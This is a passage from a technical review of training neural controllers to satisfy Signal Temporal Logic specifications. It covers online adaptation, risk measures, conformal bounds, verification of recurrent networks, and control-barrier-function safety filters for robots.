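| Robustness and penalty for broken constraints | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
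| All terms | 89.0% |

Robustness alone did badly even in the simplest environment, and the distance to the next subgoal made the largest difference. That distance is computed from the formula and the chosen times, without human demonstrations. But this comparison puts robustness at a greater disadvantage than Leung and Pavone's does, because reinforcement learning receives the robustness score only once, at the end of a run, and has no gradient to show which action to change.

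The method does not cover formulas that use "or" or "always eventually", and each formula needs its own training run. Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five unknown times.

### What one ablation can show

The designs differ most in what guides the training besides robustness.

| Method | Record of the past | Guidance besides robustness | Follows gradients through a motion model |
|---|---|---|---|
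| Leung and Pavone | LSTM | 32 or 8 human drives | yes |
| Yaghoubi and Fainekos, vehicle | none | none, but the best of 20 random starts | yes |
| Yaghoubi and Fainekos, quadrotor | none | rough motion plan | yes |
| Meng and Fan | timers in the state | often the distance to the goal | yes |
| Meng and colleagues | time, progress and flags | timed subgoals and the distance to them | no |

Leung and Pavone's ablation shows that training on robustness alone can fail on a task that the same network can learn with demonstrations. Yaghoubi's experience and the TGPO ablation make it likely that this problem is common rather than specific to one car and one obstacle. Demonstrations are a practical solution because a person can record them quickly.

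The ablation does not show that training on robustness alone must fail, even on this task, because Leung and Pavone report no training runs with different random seeds. In the TGPO experiments, the success rate of the best version had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points across seven seeds, so chance in training can matter a great deal. Chance could also explain some of the smaller differences between values of γ. The one-sided driving is harder to explain by chance, because another seed might only have produced a car that always passes on the left. The controller has to change sides abruptly as the coverage region moves, and small adjustments to a smooth network do not easily produce such a switch.

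The ablation also doesn't show that the guidance has to come from people, because Leung and Pavone did not try a rough motion plan, a distance term or timed subgoals. Their formula would suit TGPO well, since it requires the car to stay in one region at an unknown time, reach another by the end, and avoid an obstacle. But a reward for getting closer to the coverage region might lead the car straight at the obstacle, and choosing a time for a subgoal does not determine which side of the obstacle to pass. Reinforcement learning would have to find the way around through random exploration.

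Leung and Pavone varied the weight of the demonstrations but not their number, so how many are needed is also an open question. In their scenes, one demonstrated drive on each side of the obstacle might be enough. Five obstacles in a row would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of sides, and a person might have to demonstrate many of them.

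## Adapting the controller while it runs

After five rounds of adversarial training, Leung and Pavone's controller still violated its formula in 9 of 100 test drives. They therefore let the controller keep changing during the drive, which is called online adaptation. Before each action, a computer simulates the rest of the drive and, if the simulated drive violates the formula, adjusts some of the network's parameters.

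### One time step of the algorithm

The program repeats these steps at every half second of the drive:

1. Take the car's actual past trajectory and simulate the remaining time steps with the present network, several times over, drawing new random disturbances each time.
2. Join each simulated future to the actual past, compute the robustness of the whole trajectory, and average the scores.
3. If the average is zero or more, go straight to step 5.
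4. If it is negative, change the parameters of the output layers by one gradient step that raises the average, then estimate the average again. Repeat until the average is no longer negative or the number of gradient steps reaches a fixed limit.
5. Compute the next control with the current parameters and carry it out.

The output layers are the small network that turns the LSTM's output into steering and acceleration. The LSTM and the network that processes the scene stay fixed. Leung and Pavone tested limits of one and three gradient steps. They use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, however large the predicted violation is. A large violation may therefore need corrections at several successive time steps. The corrections add up because the program keeps the changed parameters for the rest of the drive.

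Changing only the output layers can compensate for errors earlier in the network. If the LSTM's state doesn't record that one of the two robots at x = 2 has already visited region A, the output layers receive the same input for both robots. But the score in step 2 uses the actual past, so the gradient favours going right for one robot and left for the other. The same kind of update can correct for a misread image, because the program scores each rollout against the true positions of the regions.

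The drawback is that the same layers compute all the later controls, so correcting the steering beside the obstacle also changes the steering near the goal. A planner, by contrast, can change each control separately.

*Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses similar gradient steps to adapt a network to a new formula. The network takes the formula as an input. If the robustness of its predicted trajectory is too low, the program adjusts the part of the network that produces the controls until robustness reaches a chosen positive value. The number of steps has no limit, so the loop may never end, but it runs before the robot starts moving. Leung and Pavone need a limit because a car on the road cannot wait. Their loop also stops as soon as the average reaches zero, which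 leaves no margin.

### Rare failures can disappear in the average

Suppose 90% of the rollouts score +0.2 and 10% score −1.0. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.0 = +0.08, so the program corrects nothing, although one run in ten would violate the formula. When successes have larger margins, the average can stay positive with more failures. In the car's task, where a success can score up to +0.5, if every success scored +0.5 and every failure −0.4, the average would stay positive until more than 55% of the rollouts failed.

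Aksaray and colleagues had already posed maximising the probability of satisfaction and maximising the expected robustness as two separate problems. The trigger uses expected robustness, while the success rate in the tests measures the probability of satisfaction.

The training loss is much less prone to this error because it gives the margin of a success only a hundredth of the weight. For the same rollouts, the loss is −0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 1.0 = +0.098, so a program that started correcting whenever the loss was positive would react, without needing further simulation.

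The program also repeats its check at every time step, so it may later catch a failure that it missed at first. Suppose the 10% of failures all come from a strong push towards the obstacle. If the push happens, most rollouts from the new state will fail, the average will turn negative, and the correction will begin. By then, the car may be too close to avoid the obstacle. At its top speed of 5 m/s, it covers 2.5 m between decisions and needs more than 4 m to stop. A push right beside the obstacle can cause a collision before the next check.

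### Quantiles and tail averages

Leung and Pavone note that another measure of risk, such as value at risk, could replace the average. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define two such measures for STL. Both treat negative robustness as a cost, but they are easier to follow in terms of robustness itself:

- Value at risk is a quantile. At level 95%, it is the score that 95% of runs reach or exceed.
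- Conditional value at risk is an average over the tail. At level 95%, it is the mean score of the worst 5% of runs.

In the example, the 95% value at risk is a robustness of −1.0, so a program using it would make a correction. At level 90% it is +0.2, because exactly 90% of the runs reach that score, and the program would do nothing. The level therefore sets the highest failure rate that doesn't trigger a correction. The tail average is −1.0 at level 90% and −0.4 at level 80%, where the worst fifth of the runs is half failures and half successes.

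A quantile is the better measure when a requirement is either met or broken, and a tail average is better when the size of the violation matters. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a 2024 survey of tail risk measures, describes two systems that both look satisfactory by value at risk, although the tail average shows that one of them does badly in its worst cases. But a tail average can also hide failures. If the failing tenth of runs scored −0.01 instead of −1.0, the 80% tail average would be +0.095, even though just as many runs would violate the formula.

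The choice also affects the repair. With the plain average, part of each gradient step goes towards widening the margins of rollouts that already succeed, while the gradient of a tail average comes only from the worst rollouts.

Rare failures are harder to estimate than an average. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten rollouts will all miss it, and it takes 29 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating a tail average can take far more. Lindemann and colleagues give an error bound that holds for any distribution of scores within a known range. For scores between −1 and 0.5, it takes about 46,000 rollouts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated 90% tail average is at most 0.1 too optimistic. This bound is cautious, so fewer rollouts may be enough. A graphics processor can simulate many rollouts at once, but with 2022 software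 it could not simulate 46,000 every half second. Leung and Pavone do not state how many rollouts they average.

A program can do part of this work before the drive. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) compares predicted with actual robustness on a set of earlier runs, then subtracts a margin from each new prediction to get a lower bound that holds with high probability. For example, if predictions were too optimistic by at most 0.3 in 95% of the earlier runs, the program would start correcting whenever the predicted robustness fell below about 0.3. The method enlarges the margin to allow for differences between the earlier runs and the present one. Adapting the controller causes such a difference.

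### How the past distorts the score

The average has a second weakness, because each score includes the part of the drive that is already over. If the car has cut 0.3 m into the obstacle, no later action can raise the robustness above −0.3, so the average stays negative and the program tries to correct the controller at every remaining step. But unless something later in the drive scores even lower, "min" selects the collision, the gradient is zero, and the program cannot improve the rest of the drive.

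A near miss can trigger a correction even when the risk ahead is unchanged. If the car has passed the obstacle with 0.1 m to spare, no rollout can score above +0.1. In the earlier example, the successes then score +0.1 instead of +0.2, the average falls to −0.01, and the program makes a correction.

*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) removes past margins from the score. Its "robustness-to-go" replaces the score of each past predicate with +∞ if the predicate held and −∞ if it did not. The result is still positive exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula, but its size depends only on the rest of the trajectory. In the paper's example, a robot starts in a narrow gap between two obstacles, which limits its ordinary robustness to 0.1 for the whole run. A planner that maximised ordinary robustness came within 0.13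 m of a person, because keeping further away would not have raised its score. With robustness-to-go, the plan stayed 0.79 m away. A trigger that averages these scores would have to cap them first, since a single infinite value would outweigh all the others.

### One hundred trials

Leung and Pavone compared five controllers on the coverage task, using 100 random initial states and scenes from the training range.

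| Controller | During the drive | Drives that satisfy the formula | Computing time per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | carries out the controls computed at the start | 48% | very short |
| Trajectory feedback | runs the trained network on each new state | 91% | very short |
| Trajectory optimisation | revises its plan if the plan would violate the formula | 93% | about 1,000 ms or more in a tenth of the steps |
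| Adaptation, at most one gradient step | adjusts the output layers if the average is negative | 100% | about 100 ms, rarely above 300 ms |
| Adaptation, at most three gradient steps | the same | 100% | about 100 ms, rarely above 300 ms |

Feedback accounts for most of the improvement, nearly doubling the success rate of the same network. Adaptation then removes the remaining failures, although with only 100 successes, the true failure rate could be almost 3%. Allowing three steps instead of one raises the mean robustness only slightly.

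Long corrections were rare. Of the 5,500 decisions in a hundred 55-step drives, fewer than 0.5% (at most 27) took more than 300 ms. A correction with all three gradient steps needs at least three estimates of about 100 ms each, plus the gradients, so any such correction must be among those 27. In nearly all the other decisions, the program probably checked the drive and found nothing to correct.

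The check takes 100 ms, a fifth of the 500 ms time step, and even a 300 ms correction fits within the step. The planner's slow decisions take two time steps or more. The simulated car does not move while the computer calculates, but a real car at top speed would travel 0.5 m during the check and 1.5 m during the correction. The program would therefore have to start its simulation from where the car will be when the control takes effect.

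Newer software could shorten these delays. In a planning test by Kapoor and colleagues, one gradient step on a 51-step trajectory took about 0.09 ms on a laptop. But their test used no neural network and a much simpler motion model, and faster scoring does not shorten the simulation itself. Leung and Pavone propose avoiding long rollouts by training another network to predict the final score from the current situation.

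### Was the baseline a fair test?

The trajectory optimiser is the gradient-based planner described earlier. It started from the trained network's plan, so its 93% success rate reflects both the network and the optimiser. This start probably helped, because the problem has poor local optima. The open-loop result shows how well the network's plan performs without revision.

Other choices put the optimiser at a disadvantage. It planned as if there were no disturbance and revised a plan only if its robustness was negative, so it would have accepted a path that passed 1 cm from the obstacle, even though the next random push might cause a collision. The adaptation averaged over such pushes. Three gradient steps per time step, the same limit as in the longer version of adaptation, may also be too few for a planner that has to adjust dozens of separate controls. A version that sampled disturbances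 or required a safety margin might have avoided some of its seven failures. Adaptation beat this planner under these limits, but it might not beat a better one.

Leung and Pavone simplified the optimiser because computing the second derivatives for the original method took about ten seconds in their software. More steps would have slowed the optimiser further.

Later experiments confirm that scoring a whole formula during operation takes a lot of computation. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that simulate many random variations of a control sequence and average them, giving more weight to the better ones. In the hardest task, a simulated rover had to pass 13 obstacles and reach a goal between the ninth and tenth second. A planner that scored the robustness of the whole run took about 1,060 seconds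 of computation for the ten-second mission and succeeded in 55% of 20 trials. Zhao and colleagues' own planner took 18 seconds and succeeded every time. It plans only a short way ahead and uses a control barrier function, a function of the state and time that stays non-negative as long as the robot keeps to the task. The robustness-based planner was run without its tuning procedure, so its success rate may be too low. The computing time is more relevant here, because adaptation also has to simulate the run to its end at every time step.

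### Beyond the training range

Leung and Pavone also tried a scene that the controller had not trained on. The coverage region was at 11 m, just beyond the 10 m limit used in training. The robustness of each drive was:

| Controller | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Open loop | −1.08 |
| Trajectory feedback | −0.29 |
| Adaptation, at most one gradient step | +0.13 |
| Trajectory optimisation | +0.27 |
| Adaptation, at most three gradient steps | +0.42 |

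The highest possible score is 0.5, so three gradient steps per decision turned a clear violation into a comfortable success. The optimiser did better than single-step adaptation in this scene. Each number comes from one drive with random disturbances, though, so a second set of drives might rank the methods differently.

Leung and Pavone show only one drive for the road construction task, which has eight demonstrations, and it adds little evidence about adaptation. They show no drive without gradient steps for comparison, so the trained controller might have succeeded without adaptation.

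Some support comes from a different kind of controller. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. A second network predicts the resulting states, and the robustness gradient adjusts the actions as they are generated, without changing the policy's parameters. In a simulated task in which a robot moves a can, violations fell from over 80% to 4%, and the robot still completed the task every time. The technique was less reliable when Kapoor and colleagues guided a diffusion model with robustness gradients, as only 52% and 63% of the generated trajectories satisfied their two formulas.

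### An attempt at repair

The gradient steps may not succeed. If the average is still negative after the last permitted step, the program applies the next control anyway. It does not check whether the new parameters are better than the old ones, and it has no fallback such as braking. Unlike a safety filter, which changes the action itself to meet a constraint, adaptation places no constraint on the next action.

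The steps are also local, so they are no better than training at moving a path to the other side of an obstacle. Adaptation can correct a route that is slightly off, but it relies on training, and therefore on the demonstrations, to find roughly the right route first.

To keep gradient updates safe, *SafeAdapt* (2026) first computes a range for each parameter. While all the parameters stay within their ranges, the controller never selects an unsafe action in any safety-critical state of the original task. After every gradient step, the method moves any parameter that has left its range back inside. The guarantee applies only to single actions in single states, so it would not cover a requirement such as "stay in the region for four seconds". A similar guarantee for Leung and Pavone's car would require a proof about all the trajectories that a recurrent network can produce under a timed formula,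 and Leung and Pavone describe verifying such controllers as an open problem.

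## The assumptions behind the method and how to test them

Leung and Pavone use the same simulator to train their controller, adapt it during a drive and test it. The results carry over to a real car only if the simulator accurately models the car's motion and disturbances, the controller has accurate information about the car's state, and the scenes resemble those used in training. The task must also be achievable in the time allowed, and the formula must express what its author intended.

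### A known model of the motion

The simulated car can stop from its top speed in about 4.2 m. On a wet road that allows only half the deceleration, it would need 8.3 m. Online adaptation may not catch the problem in time because it predicts the rest of the drive with the same model. Each prediction starts from the car's actual state, which accounts for past errors, but the predicted car still brakes twice as hard as the real one can.

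Liu, Nishioka and Belta showed in 2021 how to learn the model along with the controller. They assume that the next state has the form f(x) + g(x)u, in which the control u enters linearly, and they train one network for f and another for g. They first fit these networks to recorded runs, then train a recurrent controller using robustness gradients computed through the learned model. They run the new controller to collect more data from the states that matter for the task, then repeat both steps.

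A controller can score well on a learned model by exploiting the model's errors. To discourage this, the program randomly switches off a few units of the model networks in each simulated run, so the controller has to do well on average across slightly different models.

In simulation, a robot arm with seven joints had to hold its gripper in one region for half a second, then in another, without hitting an obstacle. The controller set the joint torques directly. Over five training cycles, its success rate from 100 random starting positions rose from 0% to 2%, 14%, 83% and 100%. This took 180 runs of the arm, whereas Aksaray and colleagues' Q-learning had needed 2,000 for a much easier task. On three real wheeled robots, a controller trained on 13 minutes of driving succeeded in all 20 trials. The method still assumes that the controller observes the full state and that the true motion has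 no randomness.

Later methods mostly avoid the problem or bound it. The reward machines and timed subgoals described earlier use reinforcement learning, which needs trial runs but no gradient through a model. The trial runs usually come from a simulator, so an inaccurate simulator is still a risk. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a controller that keeps the learned model but tightens its safety constraint by a statistical bound on the model's error. The bound requires measurements from the real system.

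### Disturbances from a known distribution

The simulated car receives a new, independent push every half second. Real disturbances often persist, as when a crosswind or a misaligned wheel pulls the car to one side. Over sixteen half-second steps, independent errors of typical size σ partly cancel and add up to about 4σ, but a constant error of σ adds up to 16σ. A controller trained only on independent pushes may never have had to correct a steady drift.

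One alternative is to require success against every disturbance up to a fixed limit. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game, and computes the states from which the controller can always win. Manganaris and colleagues note that the traditional computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that newer versions approximate the answer with a neural network. The engineer also has to choose the limit. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and if the limit is set very high, there may be no state from which the controller can always win.

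### A fully observed state

The car in the 2022 tests receives its exact position, heading and speed, and a perfect map. If its position estimate can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, a measured clearance of 0.2 m may be a collision. A safety margin can handle such bounded errors, since a drive with a measured clearance above 0.3 m is still safe, but it cannot handle an obstacle that the car has not detected.

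*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot actions. It adds the STL formula as a third input, encoded as a graph of the formula's operators. The method doesn't require a known motion model or disturbance distribution, because it trains on recorded trajectories that a program has scored against many formulas.

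During training, the policy first imitates trajectories that satisfy the given formula. It then learns from pairs of trajectories with the same instruction and similar starting conditions, one satisfying the formula and the other violating it. The test task was to fly a simulated drone through warehouses, visiting regions in a given order.

| Formulas in the test | Satisfied by a policy that ignores the formula | After imitation | After both stages | Instruction carried out, before and after |
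|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 61.7% | 82.0% | 90.5%, 89.0% |
| Known structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 64.5% | 82.0% | 89.3%, 87.5% |

Wang and colleagues also tried adding smoothed robustness to the imitation loss, an approach close to Leung and Pavone's. On the formulas used in training, this raised satisfaction to 76.2%, but the drone carried out its instruction only 68.5% of the time. Doubling the weight on robustness raised satisfaction to 78.8% and lowered task completion to 45.0%. The robustness term kept rewarding larger margins after the formula was satisfied, which made the drone worse at its task.

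Many of these formulas are easy to satisfy by accident, as the first column of percentages shows. The predicates also involve only the drone's own coordinates, so the test does not show that the policy can recognise an object in an image and keep a required distance from it. The policy acts on the latest images and has no record of earlier ones.

*GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas that refer to objects in the scene, and its network has to find those objects in the images. The robot carries out the first part of a generated plan, takes new images and plans again, and the network also receives earlier images. With a simulated robot arm and 256 attempts per task, the network solved 69 of 128 tasks without earlier images and 80 with one compressed earlier image. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* compared controllers with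 and without memory on a fully observed robot. Both satisfied the formula, and memory only made the routes smoother and more direct. The tasks differ, but it makes sense that memory helps more when the current observation is incomplete.

Success on the first attempt is still rare. In a test with a simulated car, Liu, Zheng and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of K attempts satisfied the formula:

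| Method | K = 1 | K = 128 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MSP, an earlier visual planner | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Logic-VLA, adapted to the car | 1.6% | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| GraF-VTA | 17.2% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

A robot on the road has one attempt, so the first column is the relevant one. The last column shows that chance was not the only problem, because GraF-VTA failed all 1,024 attempts on 46 of the 128 tasks. Logic-VLA's success rate fell from about 80% on the drone to under 2% here, partly because a competing group adapted it to another robot. The drop also shows that a success rate means little without the formulas and scenes used to measure it.

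### Scenes like the training scenes

Leung and Pavone's network could in principle take any map as input, but a single number determined each training scene. An obstacle one metre off the midpoint between the two regions would give a map unlike any in the training set. Their one test outside the training range moved the first region further along the same line, so it did not test this kind of change.

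Training on more varied scenes helps, but no training set includes every scene. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that flag states unlike the training data while the robot runs, so that it can stop and a person can take over. However, these monitors can also flag states that are unfamiliar but safe. Such a monitor would have flagged the drive outside the training range, which adaptation turned into a clear success.

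### A task that is possible in time

Leung and Pavone restricted their scenes partly so that the task would stay feasible within 55 steps. A change of scene can easily make a task impossible. For example, their second formula, for the road construction site, requires the car to drive slowly within 1.2 m of any obstacle but faster in the goal region. If the whole goal region is within 1.2 m of a cone, no controller can satisfy both requirements.

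The method cannot detect this. Training would treat the scene as another failure to correct, and the adversarial search would keep adding similar scenes to the training set. During a drive, the predicted robustness would stay negative, and the program would adjust the network at every time step without success.

*Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (2026) checks feasibility separately. It trains a network to estimate the states from which the system can physically reach each target in a sequence, then uses these estimates to judge whether a formula is achievable. An error in the estimates could still lead the method to reject an achievable formula or accept an unachievable one.

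### A formula that says what its author means

The formula for the 2022 coverage task is weaker than its English description. As noted earlier, its "until" reduces to a plain "and" under the paper's robustness rule, and only the last step counts for the second region. The car can brake hard enough that it could be moving at almost 2 m/s half a second before the end and still satisfy the formula.

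Under the paper's definition in words, the car could skip the first region, and the gradient would contain no information about that region. The experiments evidently used the robustness rule, because the controller that missed the first region scored lower.

A formula closer to the intention is

((not in the second region) until (always[0,8] cov)) and always[51,55] (in the second region and slow) and always not obs.

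Here "until" matters because "not in the second region" can stop being true at any moment. The drive must also spend its last two seconds in the second region. The table compares the versions on drives that avoid the obstacle.

| Drive | Intended verdict | Published formula, robustness rule | Published formula, definition in words | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region for four seconds, then second region to the end | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
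| Second region only | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Second region, first region for four seconds, second region to the end | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| First region for four seconds, second region only at the last sample | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

An engineer can run this kind of check before training. It requires a program that computes robustness and a few hand-drawn trajectories, most of which should violate the specification.

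### What a hundred successes prove

If a controller fails each drive independently with probability p, it passes n drives in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability is 5% when p = 2.95%, so after 100 successes in 100 trials we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 successes in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995. At the same confidence level, the 20 successes with the wheeled robots in 2021 only bound the failure rate at about 14%.

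This calculation remains valid with online adaptation. Each of Leung and Pavone's drives starts from the same trained network, so each drive is a trial of the whole procedure, including the gradient steps. If the car kept its adjusted parameters from one drive to the next, the trials would no longer be independent.

A more common mistake is to choose a controller by its score on the same trials used to evaluate it. A controller that fails 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 drives in a test. If an engineer tests 20 such controllers and keeps the best, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is 11%. The chosen controller therefore needs to be evaluated on a new set of trials.

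The bound also covers only the average failure rate across the test conditions. In the coverage task, the position of the first region varied over 9 m. A controller that failed at every position within one 25 cm stretch would have a failure rate of 2.8%, which is consistent with 100 successes, but it would fail every time for someone who always needed the car to stop in that stretch.

### Conformal prediction

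Conformal prediction gives a bound on the error of each new prediction. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs and notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. The largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 95th smallest of these errors with probability at least 95%. In general, for N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

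The argument assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With fewer than 19 recorded runs, k exceeds N, and the method gives no finite margin at the 95% level.

For STL, *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) draws a tube of this radius around the predicted trajectory and computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory inside it. If the predicted path clears an obstacle by 0.6 m and the radius is 0.4 m, the lowest robustness is +0.2. With a radius of 0.7 m, it is −0.1, and a safety override takes control.

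The 95% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs, and an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version, which replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to give confidence 1 − δ that the margin is large enough. With α and δ both at 5%, the replacement value is positive only if there are at least 600 runs. With 1,000 runs, the margin is the 989th smallest error.

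Exchangeability fails when conditions change between the recorded runs and the new one, so a margin computed from runs on dry roads may not hold on wet ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that such a change can make a learned formula's verdicts much less reliable, even if the correct verdict for each trajectory stays the same.

A larger margin can compensate for a small change in conditions. If no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between the old and new conditions, a margin calibrated at 98% still holds with probability at least 95%. If the difference can be 5 points, keeping that 95% would require a margin that never fails, which no finite number of runs can provide. The engineer usually has to assume a limit on the difference before seeing the new conditions.

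Changing the controller can change the conditions too. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car's plan depends on how far a nearby pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, but the pedestrian's behaviour depends on how the car drives. Records from a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with runs in which the car accelerates hard.

They handle this by changing the plan in limited steps. If changing each control by at most Δ can move the pedestrian's path by at most βΔ, the old margin plus βΔ is valid for the new plan. The car then drives with the new plan, records new runs and computes a new margin. The guarantee holds at every stage, but it requires knowing β, which limits how strongly a person reacts to the car and depends on the length of the plan. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* similarly preserves guarantees when feedback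 controllers are updated.

For Leung and Pavone's car, the recorded runs should therefore include online adaptation.

### Proofs about recurrent controllers

A proof can cover every starting state in a set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the exact set of states that a system with a recurrent controller can reach. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, x). If a unit's input can be positive or negative, the calculation needs a binary variable to cover both cases, so it has the same difficulty as mixed-integer planning.

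Zhang and Xu's example has two carts with springs and dampers. A network with 4 memory units models the carts, and a second network with 8 memory units controls them. The number of units that needed a binary variable was 3 at the second step and 9 at the fifth. At that rate, it would exceed 100 by step 55. To limit the growth, they treat only some units exactly and replace each of the others with a triangle that contains both cases. The computed set can then be too large but never too small. If it does not touch the obstacle, the system is safe, and if it does, the result is inconclusive. The proof applies to the network that models the carts, and the carts themselves may behave differently.

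Leung and Pavone's controller is much more complex than this example. It has an image network and an LSTM whose gates multiply signals together, and it runs for 55 steps under random disturbances.

When the predicates are linear, ReLU units can compute the robustness score exactly, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method that combines the controller, the model and the formula into one network that maps the initial state to the robustness score, then uses standard tools to check whether the score can be negative.

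A variant samples initial states instead. If a sampled state has robustness 0.2, and robustness changes by at most 10 per metre, then every state within 2 cm also satisfies the formula. Covering a 9 m line takes 225 such samples, but covering four dimensions of that size takes at least 2.6 billion. The method estimates this maximum rate from data, and if the estimate is too low, the certificate is wrong. Both versions assume that no random disturbances affect the motion.

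*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) allows for randomness. A program trains a second network as a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system meets a temporal specification. A logic solver then checks these properties for all states, not just the sampled ones. The solver requires a fully known model. The resulting controllers use only the present state, so engineers would have to add the memory that STL tasks require to the state by hand.

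The policies that act on camera images are even harder to verify. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools handle only small or moderately deep feedforward networks, and work on transformers and diffusion models has only begun. Online adaptation makes even a small network harder to verify, because a proof applies to fixed parameters and each gradient step during a drive changes them.

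## Safety filters on learned controllers

Proving properties of large networks is still mostly infeasible, but a program can check each action just before the robot carries it out. Runtime enforcement monitors a running system and changes its actions so that a specification holds. It treats the controller as a black box, so the same program can be used with an LSTM, a vision-language-action model, or a network that keeps changing through online adaptation.

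### Monitors, shields and filters

Programs that watch a controller differ in what they do about a bad action:

- A monitor reports it. A person or another program then has to react.
- A shield overrides a discrete choice. If the controller picks "forward" and this could lead to a violation, the shield blocks it and leaves the other actions available.
- A safety filter makes the smallest change to a continuous action, such as a speed or a steering angle, that meets the constraint.

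Enforcement must meet two requirements set out in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The system's behaviour must satisfy the specification, and actions that would not have led to a violation must pass unchanged. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a robot with its motors off never hits anything and a shield that never intervenes changes no actions.

For safety rules in a finite model, there is a shield that keeps the system safe while interfering as little as possible. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) explain in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that this shield blocks exactly the actions after which no strategy could guarantee safety. They give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe when parked but deadly at high speed.

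Suppose a car moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is moving at two cells per step, with five free cells before a wall. If it speeds up to three, it will have two free cells left but need at least three to stop (two, then one), so it will hit the wall. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, even though the next position is free. If the car keeps its speed, it will have three free cells left and need only one to stop.

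The shield must store the previous position to compute the speed. Cano and colleagues prove that it must store the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and the last three for a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Computing the shield also requires a finite set of states, so this method has the same difficulty with continuous systems as the automata methods. Safety filters usually avoid a grid of states by using a function of the continuous state.

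### The control barrier function

A control barrier function b gives each state a number that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time, the filter requires

b(z_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) · b(z_t), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.7, a margin of 1.0 can fall no lower than 0.3 in one step, 0.09 in two, and 0.027 in three. It never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At α = 0 the margin cannot shrink, and at α = 1 it can fall to zero in one step.

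At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the control u closest to the controller's proposal u_ref:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to b(f(z_t, u)) ≥ (1 − α) · b(z_t) and the limits on u.

Suppose a robot moves in a plane by adding u to its position, and a wall stands at x = 5, so the margin is b = 5 − x. At x = 4 the margin is 1. If the controller proposes the move (0.5, 0.4), the margin falls to 0.5 and the filter leaves the move unchanged. The move (0.9, 0.4) would leave a margin of only 0.1, so the filter changes it to (0.7, 0.4). The robot approaches the wall more slowly but keeps its sideways motion.

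If the controller keeps outputting (0.9, 0), the robot moves by 0.7, then 0.21, then 0.063, and almost stops in front of the wall. The filter prevents the collision but does not compute a route around the wall.

### A filter on a recurrent network

In 2020, Liu and colleagues combined such a filter with an LSTM controller for STL tasks. In their first task, the STL formula required a robot to visit region A or B between steps 1 and 10, then region C between steps 11 and 20, and always avoid a fixed obstacle. Up to four circular obstacles could also appear at random positions. The LSTM was used to satisfy the formula, and the filter was used to avoid the circular obstacles.

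The barrier for each circle is the squared distance from its centre minus its squared radius. For a circle of radius 1, a barrier value of 1.0 means the robot is 0.41 from the edge. With α = 0.7, the value they used, the robot may be as close as 0.14 from the edge at the next step.

They generated each training trajectory as follows:

1. A solver plans the remaining steps to maximise robustness, ignoring the circles. The first control in this plan is the reference control.
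2. The filter changes the reference control if it would bring the robot too close to a circle.
3. The robot carries out the filtered control, but the program records the unfiltered reference control as the label for the current state.
4. The solver plans again from the new state, and so on until step 20. The program keeps the trajectory if it satisfies the formula.

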